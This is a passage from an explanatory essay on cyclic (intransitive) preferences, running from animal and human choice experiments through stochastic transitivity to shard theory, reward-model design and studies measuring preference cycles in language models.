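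The explanation was that one smell changed how the worms responded to another. When the air in the dish contained a moderate amount of diacetyl, trimethylthiazole repelled the worms instead of attracting them, but trimethylthiazole in the air did not change their attraction to diacetyl. Recordings from the worms' sensory neurons showed a similar asymmetry.

Each dish held many worms, so the result could have been a majority cycle among worms with different rankings. To check, Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most of them now chose diacetyl, so they did not have a separate ranking of their own. Full cycles were rare, however, appearing in 3 percent of the 243 sets of three different chemicals that could be classified with confidence. In more than 85 percent of pairs, the worms went to whichever option attracted them more on its own.

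Iwanir and colleagues point out that the effect has to be asymmetric. Let m(x,y) be the amount by which the presence of y reduces the attraction of x. The worm prefers x to y when

U(x) − m(x,y) > U(y) − m(y,x).

If m(x,y) and m(y,x) are equal, they cancel, and the worm chooses by U alone. For the foraging animal, the two terms differ even though each place arouses one drive. When A makes the animal hungrier, each extra unit of weight on food adds 3 to A's total but only 2 to B's.

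Weights can also depend on the pair when no option arouses anything. Many sensory systems respond to a stimulus in proportion to the other stimuli around it, which neuroscientists call *divisive normalization*. Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, propose that people value options in this way, by comparing them two at a time on one attribute at a time. In the simplest version, a place's score on a drive becomes its share of the two places' combined score. The animal then prefers x to y when

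Σᵢ wᵢ [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)] / [uᵢ(x) + uᵢ(y)] > 0.

This is a weighted sum of differences in which the weight on drive i is wᵢ divided by uᵢ(x) + uᵢ(y), so a one-point difference counts for more when both scores are low. If the three drives have equal weights, an ordinary sum gives a three-way tie. Between A and B, the normalized differences are 0.20 for food, −0.50 for safety and 0.33 for novelty. Their sum is slightly positive, so the animal prefers A. The same three numbers appear in a different order for the other two pairs, so the animal also prefers B to C and C to A, which completes a cycle. With the original weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the animal ranks the places B, A, C, as it did before.

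Landry and Webb show that their theory predicts cycles of the majority-rule kind. Each fraction depends only on the ratio of the two scores, so the rule is an additive difference rule applied to the logarithms of the scores. The function that transforms the differences is curved, so by Tversky's theorem some options must form a cycle when there are three or more drives and enough variety among the options. In general, an agent that transforms a difference δ into φ(δ) gives that difference a weight of φ(δ)/δ, which depends on the pair of options being compared.

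Daviet and Webb, in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, fitted pairwise normalization to two sets of choices. It predicted the choices better than a standard additive model and better than *range normalization*, which scales each attribute by the spread of scores among the available options. With only two options, the purest form of range normalization gives 1 to the better option and 0 to the worse on each attribute, which produced a cycle in the foraging example.

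In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) trace cycles in human choices to a bottleneck that blocks the processing of whichever information is less valuable at the moment. As a rough version, suppose the foraging animal compares two places on each drive and halves the lower score. The original weights, which gave a ranking before, now produce a cycle: A beats B by 0.30, B beats C by 0.675 and C beats A by 0.025. Tsetsos and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is still useful when decisions are noisy, because it often widens the gap between two options, which makes a later error less likely to reverse the choice.

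### When the best weights depend on the pair

Natural selection can also favor weights that depend on which pair of options is being compared. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, which summarizes work by John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston, gives the example of an animal that prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple. We can't infer from this whether the animal should prefer the orange to the apple, because each fruit takes a different amount of time to handle.

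Invented numbers make the reason clearer. Suppose an animal lives where two of the following foods grow. In each minute of searching, it finds each food with the probability shown. It eats whatever it finds, and has to choose only when it finds both together.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Chance of turning up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berries | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nuts | 7 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Roots | 9 | 3 | 0.5 |

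Going from berries to nuts, or from nuts to roots, brings two more units of energy for one more minute of eating. The animal should take the slower food if its best average is below two units per minute, and the quicker food if it is above two. With berries and nuts, its best average is 1.79, so it should prefer nuts to berries. With nuts and roots, its best average is 1.87, so it should prefer roots to nuts. With berries and roots, the two common foods, its best average is 2.11, so it should prefer berries to roots.

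The animal scores each food by multiplying its eating time by the value of a minute and subtracting the result from the food's energy. This is a weighted sum, but the weight on time changes with the pair of foods, because the pair determines how plentiful food is and a minute is worth more where food is plentiful. An animal that used the same weight in all three places would avoid the cycle but get less energy.

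*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) describes another route to the same result. An option that the animal doesn't choose now may still be available later as insurance against a run of bad luck, so the animal can take more risk when the alternative is safe. In both cases, recording the options only as "berries" or "roots" leaves out part of what the animal is choosing.

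### Temkin on which factors matter

The philosopher Larry Temkin makes a parallel claim about value itself in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). On what he calls the Essentially Comparative View, the factors relevant to how good an outcome is may depend on which outcome we compare it with.

His best-known arguments use a spectrum of pains. Two years of torture seem better than a slightly milder pain that lasts many times longer. That pain seems better than one that is a little milder still and lasts much longer. After enough steps, we reach a minor discomfort spread over an enormously long life. But most people think the minor discomfort is better than the torture, however long the discomfort lasts. We let duration outweigh a small difference in intensity when we compare similar pains, but duration no longer seems to matter when the pains are as different as torture and an insect bite.

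These judgments form a cycle, so anyone who accepts them all must either give one up or accept that "better than" is not transitive. Tversky's employer had a similar cycle over job applicants, but she was using a shortcut and could have been wrong about which applicant was better. Temkin claims that the comparisons themselves could be cyclic.

John Broome has objected that transitivity is a matter of logic. Donald Davidson compared "preferred to" with "longer than", and held that we must try to interpret both as transitive. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, describes a reply by the economist Paul Anand, who compared preference with matches between sports teams. The best team can regularly lose to a lower-ranked one that has the right players to beat it, and nobody thinks this is a contradiction. Veit concludes that there is no single true theory of rationality that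 could settle the question, and that transitivity is a good assumption in some models and a bad one in others.

The sports example fits an agent with pair-dependent weights, since a team's strengths matter more against some opponents than others. Davidson's example applies if the agent's drives give each option a single score, because "preferred to" is then transitive for the same reason that "longer than" is.

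### Weights that vary at random

An agent's weights may also fluctuate for no reason that an observer can see. Suppose one drive at a time controls the foraging animal, and each drive has control a third of the time, whatever places are on offer. The food and novelty drives both rank A above B, so the animal picks A over B with probability 2/3. Two of the three drives also rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so the animal makes each of those choices with probability 2/3 as well. The majority choices form a cycle, even though each choice follows one drive's transitive ranking.

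*Transitivity of preferences*, by Regenwetter and colleagues, gives a human example. A student meets his adviser on three days each week, and she teaches in a different building on each of them. He always offers her two places to meet. Over the months, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. He doubts her rationality until she explains that she always picks the place closer to where she has just taught.

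Regenwetter and colleagues call this a *mixture model*. On each occasion the agent has some transitive ranking, and the model assigns a probability to each ranking. The probability of choosing x over y is the total probability of the rankings in which x is above y.

Real drives can take turns somewhat like this. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023), mice that were both hungry and thirsty chose between two spouts, one for water and one for liquid food. A smell signaled that both rewards were available, and the first lick determined which one the mouse got. The mice took many rewards of one kind in a row and then switched at unpredictable moments, whereas a mouse that always served its greater need would have alternated regularly once the needs were equal. When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its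 last choice more than 90 percent of the time.

The experimenters could also make hungry mice thirsty by using light to activate particular neurons. This made the mice more likely to switch to water but did not guarantee it, and they went on drinking for at least ten seconds after the light went off. Richman and colleagues model the brain as drifting at random between two goals, where the relative strength of the needs makes one goal or the other easier to reach. Two options can't form a cycle, but with a third, such an animal might appear to have cyclic preferences in the long run. Three questions within a single run of choices would produce no cycle. If the controlling drive were instead drawn at random for each question, with each equally likely, a third of all sets of three answers would form a cycle.

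### The triangle inequality

Mixtures of rankings can't produce every pattern of choices. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the steps "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The sum of the three choice probabilities is the average number of steps with which the agent's current ranking agrees, so

P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2.

This is the *triangle inequality*. It holds for any number of drives and any random variation in their weights, as long as the variation doesn't depend on which pair is offered. The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2, the maximum possible for a mixture.

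Suppose instead that an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A 90 percent of the time each. These three frequencies sum to 2.7, so no mixture of rankings can explain its choices. If the agent has cyclic preferences on a fraction q of occasions, its preferences match all three choices on those occasions and at most two on the others. The sum is therefore at most 2 + q, so the agent must have cyclic preferences at least 70 percent of the time.

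The triangle inequality can fail without a majority cycle. In the story, another student's adviser chooses A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 70 percent of the time, so his majority choices give the ranking A, B, C. But he chooses C over A the other 30 percent of the time, which brings the sum to 2.1, above the limit of 2. If he is closer to A than to B on 90 percent of days, and closer to B than to C on 90 percent, he must be closer to A than to C on at least 80 percent. He chooses A over C only 70 percent of the time, so unlike the first adviser, he can't be choosing by distance alone.

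### The dispute over the data

Regenwetter and colleagues used the triangle inequality to re-examine the evidence for intransitive preferences. Tversky's five gambles have 20 such inequalities. For five options or fewer, any choice probabilities that satisfy all of them come from some mixture of strict rankings, so testing the inequalities amounts to testing the mixture model.

Six of Tversky's eight students violated at least one inequality. Only one student's violation was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and a second's was borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalyzed 107 data sets from other experiments in which many people each made a few choices. Twelve of these violated the inequalities. Four of the violations were significant, about as many as would be expected by chance.

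They then ran their own version of Tversky's experiment with 18 undergraduates whom they had not selected for inconsistency. The students chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets: Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for gift certificates. One student showed statistically significant violations of the inequalities on both sets of cash gambles, and nobody else did on any set. Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that preferences vary but are generally transitive.

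They also criticized the common practice of counting cycles. They arranged each student's answers into 20 rounds and counted the cyclic sets of three gambles, out of a possible 200. The student who broke the inequalities had 29 on one set of gambles and 46 on the other, while a student whose choices fitted the mixture model had 55. Forcing people to choose adds to the problem, because someone who is indifferent among three gambles and picks at random will show a majority cycle about a quarter of the time.

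The test can miss mild cycles. One of Tversky's students, who usually chose a over b but e over a, broke six of the 20 inequalities. His largest sum was 2.15, and the test gave a p-value of 0.34. With 20 choices per pair, a person with a mixture of transitive rankings could easily produce these numbers, but so could a person with a true cycle who makes errors. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect about 77 percent of violations, but they drew those violations at random from all possible patterns, many of which are further from the limit than this student's.

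Birnbaum objected to the test's assumption that a person's repeated choices are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. In his own experiments, many people seemed to change their preferences systematically over the course of a study. He also pointed out that a mixture of preferences can satisfy the triangle inequality even if some of them are cyclic. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and has the reverse preferences the other half, each choice probability is one half. The sum is 1.5, which satisfies the inequality, although the person never has a transitive ranking. Birnbaum therefore examines whole patterns of answers instead of separate proportions. He too finds very few people with true cycles, so the two sides disagree more about method than about how common cycles are.

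Others think some cycles are real. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments by Butler and Pogrebna that used a puzzle by Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła. Suppose one gamble pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal probability, another pays $1, $6 or $8, and a third pays $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average. But the first has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, the second has the same chance of paying more than the third, and the third has the same chance of paying more than the first. Someone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more will choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna concluded that the cycles they observed came from intransitive preferences rather than noise.

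Ranyard and colleagues found that a pretest can identify people who will cycle. This is evidence against random error, but a stable mixture of rankings would also carry over from the pretest to the main experiment. The mixture model does not explain why these rankings occur in these proportions, whereas the threshold and trade-off models predicted the direction of Tversky's cycles in advance. Regenwetter and Guo later developed a probabilistic version of the lexicographic semiorder in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?* so that researchers could test Tversky's own explanation just as strictly as the mixture model.

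### Fixed weights with noise

The weights may also stay fixed while the agent makes errors in comparing the totals. Suppose it chooses x over y when U(x) − U(y) plus a random error is positive, and that the error is as likely to be above zero as below it and has the same distribution for every pair. Then

P(x,y) = F(U(x) − U(y)),

where F is an increasing function with F(0) = ½. If P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least ½, neither U(x) − U(y) nor U(y) − U(z) is negative. Their sum, U(x) − U(z), is therefore at least as large as either of them. Since F is increasing,

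P(x,z) ≥ the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z).

This is *strong stochastic transitivity*. It implies both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, the less strict condition that Tversky tested in his experiments. The table illustrates these implications with four choosers.

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Triangle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser who picks the nearest place | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | No | Yes | No |
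| Her colleague | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed weights with noise | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frequent cycle | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No | No | No |

Strong stochastic transitivity depends on the errors being alike for every pair. If place C is harder to judge than place B, A may beat C less reliably than it beats B. With independent, normally distributed errors, the probability of choosing x over y depends on the difference between their totals divided by the spread of the combined error. The difference between x and z is the sum of the other two differences, while the spread for x and z is at most the sum of the other two spreads, so P(x,z) is at least as large as the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y,z). This weaker condition, called *moderate stochastic transitivity*, still rules out majority cycles.

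An agent with fixed weights and noisy choices can still give cyclic answers when asked about each pair once. For the third chooser in the table, the chance of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108, and the chance of the reverse cycle is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.112. This agent therefore gives cyclic answers 22 percent of the time, even though its underlying ranking has no cycle. Someone who flipped a coin for every answer would do so 25 percent of the time.

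If the answers are independent and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the chance of a cycle is at most 25 percent. Let p be the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C), both of which are at least ½. The chance of a cycle is highest when P(A,C) is as low as the condition allows, which is p. It then equals p(1 − p), which is never more than ¼. May's 27 percent is slightly above that limit, but with only 62 students the excess could be chance. It is more telling that all 17 of his cycles went the same way, because noise of this kind produces roughly as many in one direction as in the other.

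The chance of a cycle also depends on how large the differences between the totals are relative to the noise. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, gave six marmosets choices between five foods when they were sated, slightly hungry and hungry. Each monkey chose between every pair twice in each condition. On average, 15.8 percent of possible sets of three choices were cyclic when the monkeys were sated, 15.4 percent when slightly hungry, and 5.4 percent when hungry.

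A change of state could have produced cycles by changing the monkeys' rankings, as in the foraging example, but Yamada tested each hunger state separately and found no significant change in the monkeys' favorite foods. With only 20 choices per monkey in each state, he could have missed a modest change. Hungry monkeys chose their preferred foods more consistently.

One explanation Yamada considers is that all food is worth more to a hungry animal. In a weighted sum, hunger would then multiply all the weights by the same factor, which widens the gaps between the totals without changing the ranking. Suppose the noise follows the logistic curve, a common choice in models of this kind, and start from the chooser with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and about 0.7. Doubling the gaps reduces the share of cyclic answers from 22 to 16 percent, and doubling them again reduces it to 5 percent. An agent whose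 ranking never changed could therefore show a difference as large as the one between Yamada's sated and hungry monkeys.

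## How trained networks combine drives, and how often they cycle

Shard theorists have described more than one way an agent combines its drives, and only some of these rule out preference cycles.

### Blends, votes and bids

In *Shard Theory*, Udell argues that a utility function over all possible worlds is too large for a brain to hold, so the brain holds a simplified version made up of a few shards, each supplying one term. He pictures the large shards as negotiators, because they can influence one another and all act through the same body. With perfect negotiation, the agent would behave roughly as if it maximized one blended utility function. Worse negotiation would produce inconsistent behavior, such as a binge drinker's swings.

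A blend of drives with fixed shares is a weighted sum, so it cannot produce preference cycles. Udell writes of some shards winning a fraction of the blend, which suggests fixed shares, but an agent could renegotiate them. David and John's agreement about pizza depended on which offers they expected. If they negotiated separately over each pair of pizzas, they could use different weights each time, and their joint choices could form a cycle.

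Drives can also influence what the weights will be later. In one of Udell's examples, a student turns down the most prestigious law school that accepted her, because she dislikes her egotistical streak and expects the school to make it worse. Her choice doesn't require a preference cycle, because she can score each option by her present weights and count the change in her character as part of the outcome.

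A later version of the theory adds a planner that looks for plans that satisfy the weighted sum of the shards' preferences. With fixed weights, this agent has no cycles either. But the same account also lets the shards vote for or against each step of a plan, and voting sometimes produces cycles. Suppose each of the foraging animal's drives approves of any place that scores at least 2 on it. A then gets 0.65 of the weight, from food and novelty, while B gets 0.75 and C gets 0.60. The animal ranks the places B, A, C and cannot cycle, because a place's total doesn't depend on the alternative. If each drive instead approves of whichever of the two places on offer scores higher on it, the result is the majority vote that made the animal cycle.

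The planner has more trouble scoring options consistently when a shard is only a reflex. Someone who flinches at spiders could treat the flinch as a habit to get rid of, or as a dislike of spiders that should count against any room containing them. If she takes the first view when comparing an attic that has spiders with the cellar, and the second when comparing it with the garden, the attic gets two different scores, and a cycle becomes possible.

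Pope and Turner stress that context activates shards. A baby's juice shard is active when juice is nearby, and it then "bids" for juice, which means it makes the baby more likely to carry out plans that lead to juice. In an interview, Filan (2023) asked Pope whether a superhuman AI would show "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or be more like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". An agent could have such desires and still be coherent at any given moment, like the foraging animal before and after its meal. A cycle becomes possible if the sight of juice itself makes the baby thirstier.

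Lampreys seem to choose between behaviors by comparing the strength of signals from separate brain regions. These regions control fleeing, mating and so on, and the strength of each signal depends on the fish's surroundings and internal state. Another region, the striatum, lets the strongest signal through and blocks the others. This rule gives each behavior one number without adding anything up, so it can produce a cycle only if the presence of one option changes the strength of the signal for another.

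Critics object that shard theory leaves out most of these details. It does not define a shard precisely or specify how much weight each shard has or how the bids become an action, so it does not predict whether an agent's preferences will cycle. Critics also complain that shard theorists have been so keen to reject the idea that an agent has one utility function that they have neglected how a rational agent might emerge from a collection of shards. An observer can split almost any agent's behavior into fragments with their own triggers, even if the agent maximizes a single utility function, so finding such fragments in a network would not show that it lacks a consistent ranking.

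### Adding logits

Networks that choose from a fixed list of actions usually do the last step by addition. The final layer gives each action a number, its *logit*, by multiplying the outputs of the previous layer by weights that stay constant after training and adding the results. If different parts of the network carry different drives, each part contributes to every logit, and the logit for action a is

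z(a) = z₁(a) + z₂(a) + … + zₙ(a).

The network then turns the logits into probabilities with the *softmax* formula, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit.

If the foraging animal were such a network and its totals of 2.05, 2.10 and 1.85 were logits, it would choose A 34.8 percent of the time, B 36.6 percent and C 28.5 percent. If C became unavailable and the other logits stayed the same, the odds between A and B would not change, and the animal would choose B over A 51 percent of the time. It would choose like an agent with fixed weights and logistic noise, so its choices would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

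A network can produce cycles if it picks one drive at random to determine each choice, instead of adding the drives' logits. Suppose the three drives have equal influence. Adding their logits gives every place a total of 2, so when the animal chooses between two places, it picks each half the time. If each drive instead controls the choice a third of the time, which averages the drives' probabilities, the animal has the same majority cycle as the adviser who changes buildings.

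Shard theorists expect shards that pursue their goals strategically to gain control as training continues. In a toy model of this, each drive is a shard with a score, and the softmax formula converts the scores into each drive's chance of deciding. When the scores are equal, the three drives produce the majority cycle. Once training raises one drive's score more than 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) above the other two, that drive decides more than half of the choices, so the majority choices match its ranking.

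Adding logits guarantees a ranking only of the actions available for one input. The contributions z₁(a), z₂(a) and so on depend on the input, which is different when A is next to B than when A is next to C.

A researcher who wants to know whether a language model prefers x to y typically describes both and asks it to answer "A" or "B". The model computes logits for the two letters, not for x and y. Let s(x,y) be the logit for x's letter minus the logit for y's letter. The model's preferences have no cycles if s(x,y) can be written as U(x) − U(y), but the final addition doesn't guarantee that it can. Earlier layers may have compared x with y drive by drive and transformed the differences. The model then follows an additive difference rule, and by Tversky's theorem its preferences may have cycles even though its last step is a sum.

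### Two goals in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) provides early evidence that a small network can have several goals and that context affects which one it pursues. The network had learned to find cheese in mazes. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the part of the maze where the cheese had been during training.

The experimenters tried to predict which way the network would go in 5,000 mazes where the routes to these two places split at some square. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time. A statistical model using three features of the maze was right 82.4 percent of the time, with almost two fifths fewer errors. The network was therefore not choosing its goal purely at random.

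The straight-line distance from the square to the cheese helped predict the network's choice, even after the experimenters accounted for the number of steps needed to get there. An agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would respond only to the number of steps, so the experimenters concluded that seeing the cheese close by activates the goal of reaching it.

The experiment does not show that the network's preferences can cycle. The network had only two goals to choose between, and a cycle needs at least three. Distance from the cheese is also a property of a single option, so a network could include it in that option's score without its preferences cycling. To look for a cycle, an experimenter would have to train a network to pursue three goals and offer them in pairs, keeping each goal at the same distance in both pairs that include it.

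### One reward from several

Developers often want a system to balance several aims, such as speed and safety, but standard reinforcement learning algorithms need a single reward. They can therefore give each aim its own reward, multiply each one by a fixed coefficient and add the results. The total is a weighted sum, so it ranks all outcomes without a cycle.

The trained system need not inherit that ranking. On Udell's account, a simple learner will acquire many drives that merely correlated with reward during training. These drives could produce cycles in situations that never came up in training, or where a cycle did not reduce the learner's reward. Critics of shard theory reply that as developers train a system on more kinds of tasks, fewer features correlate with reward in all of them, so training favors systems that track reward itself. If they are right, broad training on a summed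 reward should make cycles rarer.

Language models usually get their reward from another model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a *reward model* learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that get high rewards. The usual reward model gives each response y one number, r(y), and predicts that

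P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = eᵗ / (1 + eᵗ). This is the *Bradley–Terry model*.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that a reward model that gives each response a single score r(y) cannot represent a cycle. The model's predicted log odds for y over y′ are r(y) − r(y′), and these differences add up to zero around any loop. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A 90 percent of the time each. Their log odds are about 2.2 at each step and add up to 6.6. The closest the model can get is to give all three responses the same reward and predict 50 percent for every pair, as it would if people chose at random.

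Some reward models score several qualities of a response separately. Huang and colleagues note that these models also assume transitivity, because they still base the decision on a single score or a linear combination of scores.

Their own model gives each response a reward and an arrow of length 1. To the difference in rewards, it adds a term that depends on the angle between the two responses' arrows. In the simplest case, the arrows lie in a plane and the term is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If the arrows for A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, the term is 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A. With equal rewards, the model therefore predicts a cycle in which people pick the favored response 70 percent of the time. If A's reward is higher than the other two by 1, the total for C over A falls to −0.13, and the cycle disappears.

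Huang and colleagues justify this form with a theorem that splits any set of pairwise preference scores into a part that comes from a ranking and a cyclic part. For three options, this is the same as splitting a majority vote into a part that cancels out around the loop and a part that pushes toward a cycle.

An earlier model used only the arrows. It could represent A, B and C in a cycle, but in a plane it could not also represent a fourth response that beats all three. The fourth arrow would beat only arrows less than half a turn ahead of it, and three evenly spaced arrows do not fit into half a turn. More dimensions solve this problem for some cycles, but Huang and colleagues prove that any fixed number of dimensions fails for others. In their model, a response that beats everything gets a high reward.

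A cycle also changes what the language model should learn, since no response is best. Huang and colleagues use a method that aims for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. For an even three-way cycle, that means giving each response a third of the time.

On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, their model did better than both the Bradley–Terry model and the model with only arrows, and they highlight a gain of 1.23 percent with a small language model. This is weak evidence that human judgments contain many cycles. They report especially clear gains on questions involving ties, where a more flexible model may help even without cycles. Human feedback also comes from many people, so a cycle in it may be a Condorcet cycle among people who each rank the options consistently.

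### Cycles in language models' choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for cycles in language models' choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, including "You receive a pet parrot" and one in which AIs gain the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models, 18 of them open-source, which of two states they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent.

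Mazeika and colleagues then drew random sets of three outcomes and computed the probability that a model's sampled preferences would form a cycle. This probability fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1 percent in the largest, compared with 25 percent for random answers. Larger models also had stronger preferences, choosing the same outcome more consistently across different versions of a question. The researchers concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they get larger.

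Stronger preferences alone can explain much of the fall in cycles, as they may have done with Yamada's hungry marmosets. For example, a model might have a fixed ranking, logistic noise, and three outcomes spaced evenly along its scale. If it chooses the better of two neighboring outcomes 80 percent of the time, its choices among the three form a cycle 8 percent of the time. If it chooses the better one 93 percent of the time, cycles drop to just under 1 percent, even though the ranking is the same.

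Random sets of three are also a weak test. Most outcomes in a list of 500 this varied probably differ a great deal in value, so a model can easily rank them consistently. A model could have cycles among options like Tversky's gambles, which he designed to produce them, and still have a very low overall cycle rate.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility model to the choices. It gives each outcome a normal distribution of utilities with its own average and spread, so the utility of a parrot can be less uncertain than the utility of property rights for AIs. Choices that follow this model satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity but may violate strong stochastic transitivity.

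### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters to compare items within four sets of 50. In two sets, the comparisons had correct answers (which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life). In the other two, they required judgment (which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit). The people came from the Moral Machine, an experiment that had put similar dilemmas to the public.

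Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a set many times, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions. The options had random letter labels, so that a preference for the letter A would not look like a preference for an item.

For each set of three items, the researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. A model that picks x over y and y over z 90 percent of the time, but x over z only 70 percent of the time, has a shortfall of 0.20. They averaged the shortfalls over all the triples, then simulated a model with one ranking and random errors 1,000 times to see how large the average would be by chance. For nearly every model and task, the real average was larger than chance would plausibly produce.

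The excess remained with the instructions and the order of the options held fixed. It ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. With so many comparisons, even a tiny excess is statistically significant.

Some of the violations were full cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

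The test rules out a single ranking with errors that are alike for every item, but it doesn't rule out every model with a single ranking. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the model's utilities have a standard deviation of 0.5 for x and y but 3 for z. The model would choose x over y 92 percent of the time but x over z only 74 percent, a shortfall of 0.18. The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used allows this shortfall. But it cannot produce a majority cycle like the one involving the athlete, because it satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity, which rules out such cycles.

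Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. On each occasion, the language model uses ranking k with probability πₖ. Within that ranking, it tosses a coin with probability αₖ and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with scores θₖ. The probability that it chooses x over y therefore satisfies

P(x,y) − ½ = Σₖ πₖ(1 − αₖ)[σ(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y)) − ½].

This has the form of Tversky's additive difference rule, with rankings in place of drives and an S-shaped curve as the transformation. Because the curve isn't straight, some majority choices must form a cycle when there are three or more rankings and enough variety among the items. Two rankings are enough if πₖ(1 − αₖ) differs between them.

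The researchers summarized each fit with an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 3 if three rankings share it equally. Human choices on the Moral Machine gave 2.57, from three rankings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent. The table shows the results for the language models. An asterisk marks a fit in which the estimation procedure did not settle properly.

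| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

In 19 of the 28 cases, the effective number was above 1.5. To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking. Its advantage was largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and cities.

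Some of the Moral Machine rankings make sense as moral outlooks. The main human ranking favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals, while the second favors saving doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the main human one. Neither of Gemma 3 12B's two main rankings matched either human ranking.

The factual tasks make it harder to interpret the rankings as drives. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st out of the 50 cities in its main ranking, but third in two others with a combined weight of 41 percent. The model presumably has no drive that favors Denver. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent errors about particular items "structured confusion." Such confusion could also create additional rankings in moral questions, for example if the model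 sometimes misreads a description.

Chawla and colleagues also note that errors correlated across items can look like several rankings, and their method can't distinguish the two. They say they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models, and they claim only that the models behave as if the rankings exist. They suggest looking for the rankings in the models' reasoning or internal activity. In tests with artificial data, their method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so the values close to 5 in the table are the least reliable.

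The cases with only one ranking are also puzzling. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 1.00 on half-lives, yet its excess shortfall was 0.077, one of the largest in the study. The fitted mixture didn't capture what made its choices inconsistent. The model may have evaluated an isotope differently depending on which isotope it was paired with, as the worms did with smells. Checking the triangle inequality could help to test this, since no mixture of transitive rankings can violate it.

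The two studies conflict less than their conclusions do. Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest models, with outcomes drawn at random from a varied list. Chawla and colleagues tested smaller models on items of a single kind and counted violations that fall short of a cycle. Gemma 4 31B was more consistent than the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B on all four of their tasks, with an excess shortfall of 0.033 against 0.086 on the Moral Machine. But Qwen 3.6 35B, the largest of the seven models, also had an excess shortfall of 0.086 there, so size alone did not make the models consistent.

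## What choices without cycles can and cannot show

Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest language models they tested almost never chose in cycles, and they took this as a sign of coherent values. The absence of cycles doesn't show that an agent has a single goal, because an agent that adds up several drives with fixed weights can make exactly the same choices as an agent with one drive.

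### From a ranking back to a number

If every option has a score, the agent has a ranking. Any ranking of finitely many options can also be represented by scores, which Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) prove in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* by building the scores from the ranking.

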